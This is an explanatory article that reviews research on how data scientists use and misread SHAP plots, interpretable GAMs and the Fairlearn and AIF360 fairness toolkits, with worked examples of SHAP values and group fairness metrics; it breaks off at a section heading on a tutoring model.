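# Studies of how practitioners use and misread machine-learning interpretability and fairness toolkits

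## What interpretability tools and fairness toolkits compute

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past records to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a student will need tutoring. Many accurate models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model. Interpretability tools show how a model uses its inputs, either for one prediction or overall. Fairness toolkits are code libraries that measure how a model's results differ between groups of people and offer methods for reducing those differences. Microsoft, IBM and others have released free software of both kinds so that the people who build models can find faults before anyone relies on the models.

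Since about 2019, researchers have studied whether practitioners find the faults. Most have asked the practitioners, and a few have watched them work. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported that few of the data scientists they studied could accurately describe the plots from two widely used tools. Readers need to know what the plots mean to judge a finding like that.

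Researchers call the intended users of these tools practitioners, meaning people who build, evaluate or deploy machine-learning models as part of their job. Most are data scientists or machine-learning engineers, but titles and backgrounds vary. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited data scientists from retail and financial services, engineers from legal technology firms, a manager at a consulting firm and a business analyst. One participant had studied human rights and another sociology.

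Practitioners can use these tools at several points in a project. After training a first model, they can look for signs of trouble in the data, such as a spike in predicted income at exactly age 38 because someone filled in missing ages with the average. Before deployment, they can compare results between groups, decide whether the model is ready, and explain it to a manager or customer. After release, teams should keep checking for changes in the data on vulnerable groups, according to the *Frequently asked questions* of Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit that began at Microsoft.

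### Generalized additive models

One way to understand a model is to build one that people can read. A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per input feature, a feature being a column of data such as age. The score for a person is a constant plus the height of each curve at that person's value:

score = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

A GAM's curves can bend, so it is more flexible than a linear model, which can only use straight lines. Each curve depends on a single feature, such as age, so a practitioner can plot that part of the model and see exactly how the model uses the feature.

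A pure GAM can only add its curves together, so ten more years of age change the score by the same amount for a graduate and for someone who left school at 16. This restriction may reduce accuracy, though not necessarily by much. Kaur and colleagues trained a GAM and a standard model made of many decision trees on one fairly simple census data set, and the two had test accuracies of 0.907 and 0.904.

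### SHAP values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a Python package for explaining models that people cannot read directly. Its explanations are post hoc, meaning that the software computes them after training and does not change the model. The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

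Suppose a model estimates the chance that someone earns over $50,000, and its average estimate is 0.30. For one particular person, knowing only feature A moves the estimate to 0.50, and knowing only feature B moves it to 0.40. Knowing both moves it to 0.80, the model's actual prediction. A's share of the 0.50 increase depends on which feature is added first, so the method averages A's contribution over both orders.

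| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.50, but neither feature produces its SHAP value by itself. A alone adds 0.20, B alone adds 0.10, and another 0.20 appears only when both are present. The averaging splits this joint 0.20 equally between them.

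With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only those features. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The factorials give the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each weight is ½, as in the table. With 20 features, the sum has more than half a million terms, so the package uses approximations and also shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as the TreeSHAP algorithm for decision trees.

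The mathematical argument for the method is a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only division rule that distributes the whole payoff, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are combined into one, gives each player the sum of their shares from the two games.

### Plots and units

Practitioners mostly see these numbers in charts. A local explanation shows the SHAP values for a single prediction, as bars or arrows leading from the average prediction to this one. A global explanation ranks features by the typical size of their absolute SHAP values across many predictions. The ranking depends on how those values are summarized. In the census example in SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation, age ranks first by mean absolute value, but capital gains rank first by maximum and by 95th percentile, because they have a very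 large effect on the predictions for a few people.

A dependence plot shows one feature for many people. Each dot is one person, placed horizontally by their value for the feature (age 42, say) and vertically by the feature's SHAP value for them. Dots at the same age can have different heights because the effect of age in the model depends on other features. In the census example, 20-year-olds with a lot of education get lower predictions than 20-year-olds with little. A GAM's plot has no such scatter because everyone of the same age is at the same point on the curve.

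The vertical axis usually shows log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 1.39 and 0.3 becomes about −0.85. Popular tree-based classifiers work in this unit internally. They add up the outputs of many trees, which can give any number, and then convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Under the standard "raw" setting, the explanations describe the sum before this conversion. The same change in log-odds can therefore mean different changes in probability, depending on the starting point. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

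Users can ask for probabilities instead, in which case the values add up to the predicted probability, according to SHAP's reference pages. Users who keep the default have to remember that the values are in log-odds, but the tutorial describes a rise in the "probability" of a high income between ages 20 and 40 next to a plot in log-odds. The direction is right, since higher log-odds always mean a higher probability, but the axis doesn't show the change in percentage points. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants was unsure why the tool used log-odds, but assumed there was a reason and carried on.

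### What a SHAP value is not

A SHAP value is a difference, so it can be negative and is not a probability, whatever its unit. It also carries no information about the label, the true answer for the person in question. When the model misclassifies someone, the SHAP values still add up to the model's prediction, even though that prediction is wrong.

A large positive SHAP value for education means that the model relies on education for this prediction. It doesn't show that more schooling would raise this person's income, because a model can predict well from features that don't affect the outcome. In the package's own documentation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns that it is tempting to assume the tool identifies which features a decision maker should change.

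*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) disputes even the claim that SHAP values measure how important a feature is inside the model. Its simplest example is a model with one input, whose output is 2 − (x − 1)², in a population where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value of x for that person is +2. Someone who sees that large positive value and wants a still higher score might try to raise x, but the output peaks at x = 1 and drops to 1 at x = 2.

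A deeper problem lies in v(S), the output "given only" some of the features. A model cannot run with blanks, so the software has to fill them, and there are two main ways to do so. The conditional method fills in values of B that are typical of people who share this person's A. The interventional method draws B from a reference population without regard to A. If the features are unrelated, the results agree. If they are related, which is the usual situation in data about people, both methods have a cost:

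- With the conditional method, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit, because it carries information about a feature that the model uses. Some researchers want this, since it can expose a stand-in for race. Others find it paradoxical.
- With the interventional method, the software asks for predictions about cases that cannot exist. Kumar and colleagues imagine a data set whose third column is the product of the first two; changing the third column alone breaks the rule. The model saw nothing like this in training, yet its guesses enter the explanation. Other researchers have exploited the gap by building models that discriminate against real applicants and behave well on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

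Duplicate columns are another problem because they can change the attributions even when every prediction stays the same. If the worked example gains a feature C that is an exact copy of B, the formula has three players and, under the conditional method, gives A 0.33 and B and C 0.08 each. A's share rises, and the total for the information in B falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a perfect proxy for it, two auditors who disagree about whether C counts as a separate feature will report different numbers for the same model. Such duplicates occur in real data, including the census data in Kaur and colleagues' study, which listed education twice.

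Kumar and colleagues constructed these examples, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They acknowledge that SHAP works well for linear models with unrelated features. There, the SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is about what an analyst would want. But people turn to SHAP when the model is not linear. A SHAP value can defensibly be read only as one feature's share of the gap between this output and the average output, under a particular way of filling in values for omitted features. A practitioner who wants to know whether someone corrupted a column, or whether the model relies on a coincidence, may get a useful hint from that number but will then have to investigate.

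### Fairness metrics

A fairness metric compares a model's results between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Suppose a model selects job applicants for interview from two groups of 100 people each, and the employer's records show who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 8 |
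| Selection rate | 50% | 24% |
| True-positive rate (share of the qualified selected) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of the unqualified selected) | 20% | 10% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this model's rates differ by 26 percentage points. The disparate-impact ratio divides the same two rates, 24 / 50 = 0.48, where 1 would mean parity. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, so that a qualified person has the same chance of being selected in either group, and the model meets this requirement exactly. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates, and the model's differ by 10 percentage points.

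The choice between these metrics depends largely on whether one trusts the records of who is qualified. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* suggests demographic parity where the data contain known biases, and metrics based on true and false positives where the historical labels are sound. If past managers underrated people in group B, the count of 20 qualified people reflects that bias, and an equal true-positive rate hides it. If the records are right, achieving demographic parity by raising group B's selection rate to 50% means picking 26 more people, of whom at most four are qualified.

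Tuning a model cannot remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. A group's selection rate equals its true-positive rate times the qualified share, plus its false-positive rate times the unqualified share. When the qualified shares differ between groups, as they do here, a model can meet both criteria only if its true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, meaning it selects qualified people no more often than unqualified ones.

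Many users apply a cutoff of 0.8 to the disparate-impact ratio and call anything above it fair. The cutoff comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of discrimination and a court then examines the details. Fairlearn's maintainers write that the rule "has no validity" outside this setting, and that even within it a passing score does not establish legality or fairness.

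The measured gap between groups can also depend on how finely the data is split. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, men had the higher admission rate overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, because women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Splitting the data by department reveals this pattern, but it also produces smaller groups, in which chance alone can create a gap.

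### What Fairlearn and AIF360 contain

Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) are the toolkits that appear most often in the studies of practitioners. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced IBM's toolkit, gave one of the toolkit's aims as helping to move fairness algorithms from research into industry. A comparison on Fairlearn's site, current to June 2026, lists Fairlearn 0.14.0, released that month, and AIF360 0.6.1, released in April 2024.

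Fairlearn measures fairness mainly through MetricFrame, which computes any standard performance measure separately for each group or combination of groups. AIF360 has many more metrics; Deng and colleagues counted more than 71 in 2022. Besides group comparisons, AIF360's *Getting Started* guide describes metrics of individual fairness, which measure whether similar people get similar results, and a detector that searches for the subgroup a model treats worst. AIF360 focuses on tabular data. Fairlearn's maintainers have not tried their toolkit on images or text, although its metrics work on the predictions of any classifier.

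Fairlearn and AIF360 can give different values even for a metric they share. Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, so the example above always gives 0.48. AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* lists a function for the same ratio, but the user has to name the privileged group. Naming group B by mistake gives 2.08 instead of 0.48.

Both toolkits also contain mitigation methods, which are algorithms that reduce a measured difference. Deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough, because other features reveal it. In the United States, for example, a ZIP code is often a good indicator of race. The methods can act in three places.

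Some methods adjust the data before training. AIF360's reweighing method gives each combination of group and label its own weight. In the hiring example, a qualified person in group B would count 1.75 times and a qualified person in group A 0.7 times, with corresponding weights for unqualified people, so that both groups appear 35% qualified. Fairlearn's one method of this kind, CorrelationRemover, transforms the other features so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive attribute.

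Some fairness methods change how a model is trained. Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient repeatedly retrains an ordinary classifier under a fairness constraint and combines the results. Both toolkits also offer adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the main model's predictions, and the main model is trained to make that harder.

Some fairness methods adjust a model's outputs after training. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer keeps the existing model and adjusts the cutoff for each group, so it needs to know each applicant's group. AIF360's reject option method changes only the uncertain cases near the cutoff, giving the favorable result to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable result to the other group.

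Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page lists six algorithms. AIF360's *Algorithms* page lists 15 entries, one of which is only a wrapper for a classifier from another library. Some of Fairlearn's methods include a random element, so the same applicant can get a different answer on a second run, which may surprise practitioners used to ordinary machine-learning code. Fairlearn has no automated tool for choosing among its methods. Fairlearn's maintainers caution that a guarantee about how close an algorithm drives a metric to zero "does not mean that the results are fair," and this applies to AIF360 as well.

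### How researchers have studied practitioners

In the broadest survey of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) searched computer-science databases and other sources for peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2018 and August 2025. They found 161, the earliest from 2019. The topics extend well beyond interpretability tools and fairness toolkits, to privacy, documentation and company policy.

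| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some studies used more than one method. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher observes people doing realistic work and questions them as they go. Kaur and colleagues used this method and found data scientists misreading plots. Interviews can establish that someone uses SHAP, why they use it, and what their manager thinks of it, but they are poor at revealing that the person misreads the plots, because the person does not know. The samples lean heavily toward a few countries. Around 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

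Experiments on whether explanations help people understand a model are more common than the table's count of two suggests, but many of their participants do not build models for a living. Deng and colleagues included only studies with participants from industry, so they left out those that had tested only academics, crowdworkers or end users. They also excluded papers that build or evaluate a tool without studying people.

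## Data scientists observed using SHAP and an interpretable model

Kaur and colleagues damaged a data set in known ways so that they would know the right reading of a plot in advance and could tell when someone misread it. They trained models on the data and gave them to data scientists along with an interpretability tool. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a GAM from InterpretML, a Python package that trains GAMs and plots their curves.

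The researchers wanted the damage to resemble problems that arise in ordinary work, so they first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each. The interviewees described five problems with data: missing values, data that go out of date, one category recorded under several names, the same information in two columns, and numbers sorted into arbitrary bins. They also found it hard to work out how to improve a model from a handful of its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that six interviews can't produce a complete list, but the list matches earlier research on machine-learning pitfalls.

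### Faults planted in census data

The data set, Adult Income, comes from the 1994 US census. Each row describes a person, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers altered some of the columns and wrote one question for each kind of problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
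| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Recorded federal employees under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education both as a name and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary bins | Sorted weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 people it had misclassified | 8 |

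The altered ages show how a careless repair to data can distort a model. Suppose a data set has 10,000 people, 2,400 of them high earners. Of the 250 who really are 38, 80 (32%) are high earners. Changing the recorded age of 240 other high earners to 38 raises that share to 320 out of 490, or 65%, while the shares at 37 and 39 barely change. A flexible model learns this pattern and then predicts too high an income for anyone who really is 38.

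Both tools make the problem visible. The GAM's age curve has a spike at 38, and SHAP's dependence plot has a column of dots far above those on either side. No plausible fact about the labor market would explain an advantage at only one age, so a practitioner who sees the spike should suspect the data and count the people at each age, which would reveal far too many 38-year-olds. Neither tool checks the data this way. The plots accurately show what the model learned, so someone who checks only whether they are accurate will miss the problem.

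### What eleven data scientists noticed

For the contextual inquiry, Kaur and colleagues recruited 11 researchers, applied data scientists and interns through an internal mailing list at a large technology company. Participants had spent an average of two years in their current role and rated their familiarity with SHAP or GAMs at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each got a printed tutorial and a Jupyter notebook (an interactive document for running code) that already contained the data, a trained model and example plots from the tool. Six people used the GAM and five used SHAP. After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, six of them aimed at the problems in the table, and rated their confidence after each one.

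Kaur and colleagues marked generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing the problem. Even so, they report that participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, though their counts for the individual problems give an average of 2.6.

That average makes the tools look more useful than they were, because the two problems that most people noticed hardly required a plot. Anyone might doubt that a model of 1994 incomes still works, and the question practically suggested the doubt. The other problem involved 20 misclassified people, and the right response was to recognize that so few cases couldn't show how to improve the model. The remaining four problems were in the data itself. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one of these, and did so 11 times.

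They were still confident, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 for understanding the plots and 5.0 for finding the explanations reasonable. Average confidence fell below 5 only in the exercise with the misclassified people. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the ages and found that the result matched SHAP's. The participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same corrupted column as the model, so the match was not evidence that the ages were right.

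Eleven people at one company are too few to establish a detection rate, since four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 69%. Most participants also had little familiarity with the data, whereas a practitioner at work often knows what a column should look like. Nobody attempted the task without a tool, so the counts can't show whether the plots helped or hindered. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later made that comparison in a controlled experiment. The inquiry is better evidence about how a mistake happens, because it shows that a competent person with a tutorial at hand can look at a fault and explain it away.

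### Reasons for relying on the tools, or giving up on them

Automation researchers call relying on a system too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse." Kaur and colleagues saw mostly misuse, and participants' comments as they worked give some idea of why.

Several participants trusted a tool because it was public and popular. The SHAP user who ran the test on the ages guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right." Popularity also reassured the participant who was puzzled by SHAP's use of log-odds. Others trusted a tool because of its plots. The GAM user who accepted the spike at 38 had never worked with software that drew pictures of a model, and found it "very transparent, and that makes me trust it more."

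These reasons have some merit, since widely used open-source software probably does have fewer bugs than a script one colleague wrote last week. But a good reputation is evidence about the software, which was working correctly here, whereas the fault was in the data.

Two participants, by contrast, stopped relying on the plots. One, using the GAM, objected that it was "not an explanation system" because it offered pictures without any interpretation. The other, using SHAP, began to doubt the tool when it wasn't clear how it calculated its importance scores, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and finally decided that SHAP showed little that one couldn't work out alone. This participant also noticed that the plots used different axis ranges, which made features hard to compare, and asked whether users were supposed to measure the bars with calipers. Many other participants missed the difference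 in scales and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis by Baghele (2021), repeated the inquiry at the bank ING in the Netherlands and found a different balance of results. Baghele observed ten data scientists there. He replaced the census data, which appears in both tools' published examples, with records of applicants for home-equity credit, and planted similar faults. For example, he changed the average age of credit accounts to 78 months, the mean for the data set, for 10% of the good borrowers.

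Nine of the ten noticed the resulting spike, compared with four of the 11 in the original study. As in that study, few participants noticed the less conspicuous faults. One person noticed the duplicate categories, two the redundant features and one the arbitrary bins. It's unclear why so many more people noticed the spike this time. Bank staff may be used to looking for anomalies in credit data. Baghele also had participants speak their answers instead of typing them, which made passing doubts more likely to be recorded.

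None of the ING participants cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, and their average willingness to deploy the model was 2.85 out of 7. Some objected to the model's low accuracy, and some wanted to ask business colleagues whether the explanations made sense. Baghele concluded that disuse was much more common than misuse.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because they classified similar behavior differently. When a data scientist noticed an oddity and didn't pursue it, Baghele counted that as disuse. One ING participant, for example, wondered aloud why the curve jumped at 78, called it interesting, and gave the highest ratings for both understanding and reasonableness. Kaur and colleagues had treated a very similar reaction to the spike at 38 as over-trust.

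### Plots with the wrong feature names

The survey experiment tested whether people notice when an explanation is nonsense. Kaur and colleagues recruited through company mailing lists and social media, and accepted only people who rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Of 253 responses, they removed 56 that contained gibberish or repeated the same text in every box, leaving 197. The data and models were the same as in the inquiry, but participants could not run code. Instead, they saw fixed plots and the results of commands that people in the inquiry had commonly used.

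The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the tools and either normal or manipulated plots, making four groups of 46 to 51 people. For the manipulated plots, they rearranged the feature names on the global and local explanations so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important and those with the largest appeared least important. For example, if education drove the predictions and native country hardly mattered, the chart might show native country as important instead.

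Before analyzing the data, the researchers registered eight outcomes that they would compare.

| Outcome | Normal or manipulated plots | GAM or SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the plots | No significant difference | Higher with the GAM |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | No significant difference | Higher with the GAM |
| Mental effort | No significant difference | Lower with the GAM |
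| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with manipulated plots | Lower with the GAM, for manipulated plots only |
| Rating of the model's readiness to deploy | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Voiced suspicion of the data or model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
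| Voiced suspicion of the tool | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The unchanged accuracy doesn't reflect badly on the participants, because the questions were about what the plot showed, such as which feature ranked third "according to the explanation system." A careful reader of a mislabeled chart will answer with the wrong label printed on it.

The results on trust are more worrying. People who saw the scrambled plots had less confidence in the model, so the content of the explanations made some difference. But they were no more likely than people who saw the correct plots to write down a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready to deploy. Across all the groups, only 18.3% rated the model low for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds were in favor.

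Their written reasons help explain this. Many relied on the performance figures and their own experience of "such numbers," and referred little to the plots. Others made up a story to fit what they saw. One participant, who was shown scrambled SHAP plots, found it entirely sensible that a white, college-educated, married person with a full-time private-sector job should have a high income. Another, whose plots were correct, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. People can explain almost any ranking of plausible features in this way, so a story that fits is poor evidence that the ranking is right.

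The skeptics tended to ask for information the plots didn't contain. One wrote that a model with no overall test score was "far away from deployment." Another asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Kaur and colleagues saw the skeptics as the ones using the tools as intended, because they treated an odd plot as a reason to investigate.

The researchers ran five planned comparisons on each of eight outcomes, 40 tests in all. They did not correct for this number, reasoning that they made only a few comparisons for each outcome. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 tests would come out significant by chance alone. The drop in confidence in the model is too large to be one of these (F = 25.05). The null results are less certain. With about 50 people in each group, the tests could have missed a modest fall in deployment ratings, and nobody in the survey was going to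 deploy anything or be held responsible for the consequences.

The degrees of freedom reported for the drop in confidence imply that the analysis included just over 100 people, not 197, and the article's text does not explain the difference.

Participants may have had suspicions that they didn't volunteer. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked about errors directly. In an online survey, 21 people examined a model of California house prices with SHAP and with LIME, a tool that explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model to similar cases. Weber had corrupted the income figures for a quarter of the expensive areas and swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least. As a result, latitude appeared to affect the model's predictions a great deal and longitude hardly at all. When asked whether they could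 detect any errors in the data or the model, two participants found a fault when using SHAP and one when using LIME. Confidence in the model was high with both tools.

Fourteen of Weber's 21 participants were computer science students, so the result is weaker evidence about working practitioners than the survey by Kaur and colleagues. But it makes it less plausible that people noticed the mislabeling and kept quiet.

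### What participants thought the scores were

One explanation for these failures is that people did not know what the plots showed. Kaur and colleagues asked the survey participants to describe both axes of each plot. One axis always showed a score, labeled "Score" for the GAM and "SHAP value" for SHAP. Three of the researchers sorted the descriptions until they agreed on every one.

| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | Plot of one feature | Global explanation |
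|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The top row is the best-known result, but it's a harsh measure. To count as accurate, a participant had to explain in writing what the score represented, near the end of a survey that took 44 minutes on average. The answer "SHAP value" could have come from someone who understood the term or someone who didn't. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble separating a general grasp of the plots from a deeper understanding of the scores.

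The bottom row is more informative because the people in it gave a definite answer. Many mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the label, which is the person's true income group. Both errors matter in practice. For example, someone who makes the second error and thinks a dependence plot shows real incomes will read the spike at 38 as a fact about 38-year-olds, when it only describes the model.

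These percentages probably don't cover all 197 people either. The 1.9% figure is impossible with 197 people, since three would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%. It would fit two people out of 107, which is about half the sample. The overall finding would still hold in that case, since roughly half the descriptions were wrong for every type of plot.

Some participants also planned to use the plots to check automatically for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which neither tool does. This may be the most dangerous misunderstanding, because a team that thinks SHAP has already checked for bias has little reason to use a fairness toolkit.

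### The GAM compared with SHAP

People who saw the GAM's plots read them more accurately, were more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort than people who saw SHAP's. All three differences appeared in two separate groups of participants, one shown normal plots and the other manipulated plots, so chance is an unlikely explanation even without a correction for the number of tests. GAM users also, appropriately, lost more confidence in the model when the labels were scrambled.

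The cause of the advantage is less clear, because the two tools explained different models. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to explain one GAM both ways, but calculating SHAP values for it took too much computing power, so they used SHAP on a tree-based model built with LightGBM. That model lets features interact, so SHAP's plots had more to show than the GAM's did. The GAM's plots may be easier to read because the software draws them better or because they contain less information.

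This matters little to a practitioner choosing between the two packages, since the model comes with the plots, but it matters a lot to someone who already has a complicated model and wants to understand it. The experiment shows that a simpler model with its own plots was easier to read, but not that a redesigned SHAP plot would help that person.

Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft Research, which developed the algorithm behind InterpretML, and Kaur and colleagues list the package as a related tool on their project page. They registered the comparisons in advance, which limits the room for favoritism in the analysis but not in the choice of task. Even with the easier tool, participants could not say what the scores meant, and their deployment ratings were no more cautious.

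### Whether experience protects against misreading

If the mistakes come from inexperience, companies could solve much of the problem by giving the tools to senior staff. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings as mixed on whether designers should tailor explanations to characteristics such as prior experience.

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer or used it more in their daily work read the plots more accurately. Familiarity with interpretability or with the particular tool did not significantly predict accuracy after adjusting for general experience. Together, the background measures explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

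More experienced people were also more reluctant to deploy the model. The coefficient was −0.02 on the seven-point scale. The researchers do not state the unit for experience, but if it was months, four more years would go with a rating about one point lower. They had not planned these analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

They also report that experience was "strongly negatively correlated" with confidence that the explanations were reasonable. The correlation was −0.17, which most statisticians would call weak. Squaring it gives 0.03, so experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in that confidence. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, or about 7% of the variation. More experienced data scientists tended to be less confident, but experience was a poor predictor of how much someone trusted the explanations.

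Individual cases support this. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties because those people would soon be older and the model did not account for that. Another, who had four years of experience and saw scrambled plots, noticed no "red flags." Accuracy was much more strongly related to people's confidence in their own understanding (0.49). People in this study who felt lost often were, and could have taken that feeling as a signal to stop.

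Experienced people may simply rate their own ability more highly. In a separate survey of 17 people, Weber found that those with several years of data science experience were generally more confident in interpreting SHAP and LIME. Half of the experienced group found the tools at least somewhat useful for finding faults, while the less experienced ranged from uncertain to skeptical. Weber suspects that experts use the tools to confirm what they already believe, but did not compare how well the two groups found the planted faults.

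*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how 12 experts and 11 novices used SHAP. Its four authors include Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the 2020 study. The researchers gave participants a notebook with passenger records from the Titanic, a tree-based model that predicted who survived, and SHAP plots with a tutorial. Participants thought aloud as they explored the data, and they could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and the researchers interviewed them about how far they had relied on SHAP. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

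Naqvi and colleagues struggled to find genuine experts. Their first call, on Reddit and LinkedIn, brought 400 responses with high scores on a standard AI literacy test. In the interviews, most participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts. Anyone surveying practitioners online now faces the same problem. A filter for gibberish was enough in 2020, but it won't catch a fluent answer from a chatbot.

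The final groups are not as distinct as their names suggest. The researchers planned to classify people as experts if they scored 67% or more on the literacy test and as novices if they scored from 33% to 66%, with rare adjustments when the interview gave a different impression. But seven of the 11 novices scored above the expert cutoff, and one of the 12 experts scored 45%. One novice had a score of 94%, 40 months of work experience and a self-rating of 6 out of 7 for familiarity with interpretability tools. The interviewers may have judged these people correctly, since the first round had shown that a high score could mean little, but the division still depends mostly on their judgment. The study also compares people at the start of their careers with people only slightly further along, since nobody was over 30 and half the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience.

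Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. The difference is about the size of its standard error, so it isn't good evidence that novices read the plots better, and it doesn't support the idea that experts do. Both groups were very confident in their answers, with an average rating of about 6 out of 7.

Experts and novices differed in how they worked. Experts began with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, then used SHAP, if at all, to check them. Novices went quickly to the plots to build their understanding. They spent more of the session on the tutorial (12.1%, against 8.7% for experts), studied each plot closely and returned to the plots before answering. Naqvi and colleagues think this thoroughness explains the novices' good scores.

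The novices had little to check the plots against. One wrongly recalled from a dependence plot that men on the Titanic were more likely to survive than women, and was satisfied when a single prediction seemed to agree. Women survived at a far higher rate, and another novice read the plots that way. Naqvi and colleagues quote the remark to illustrate how novices reasoned from individual cases, but don't comment on the error. Comparing the survival rates for men and women would have exposed it, and experts habitually ran checks like that.

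Experts did not always understand SHAP either. After the tutorial, one was still unsure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the change in the prediction for each unit of the feature. It isn't, but the participant knew that something was missing and was unwilling to base decisions on the number. Others wrote their own code or said they would rather plot the ages directly. So experience seems to have helped people avoid acting on a plot they didn't understand more than it helped them understand it.

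The drawback of this caution was that many experts stopped consulting the plots once they felt they had seen enough, and then relied on intuition formed from their first impressions. Naqvi and colleagues planted no faults in the data, so they could not count how many each group would have missed. However, some plots suggested that the model had been fitted too closely to a few unusual passengers. Several experts took this as a defect of SHAP and trusted the tool less. Only two recognized that the plots reflected a problem with the data or the model. An expert who likewise blamed SHAP for the spike at age 38 would leave the false ages in the data.

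## Practitioners observed using Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

Fairness work rarely has a single correct answer, because people can reasonably disagree about which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap to accept. Researchers therefore usually can't test practitioners against planted faults, as Kaur and colleagues did, and have mostly watched them make these choices and asked for their reasons. Two studies did this with Fairlearn and AIF360.

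### A tutoring model for Portuguese schools

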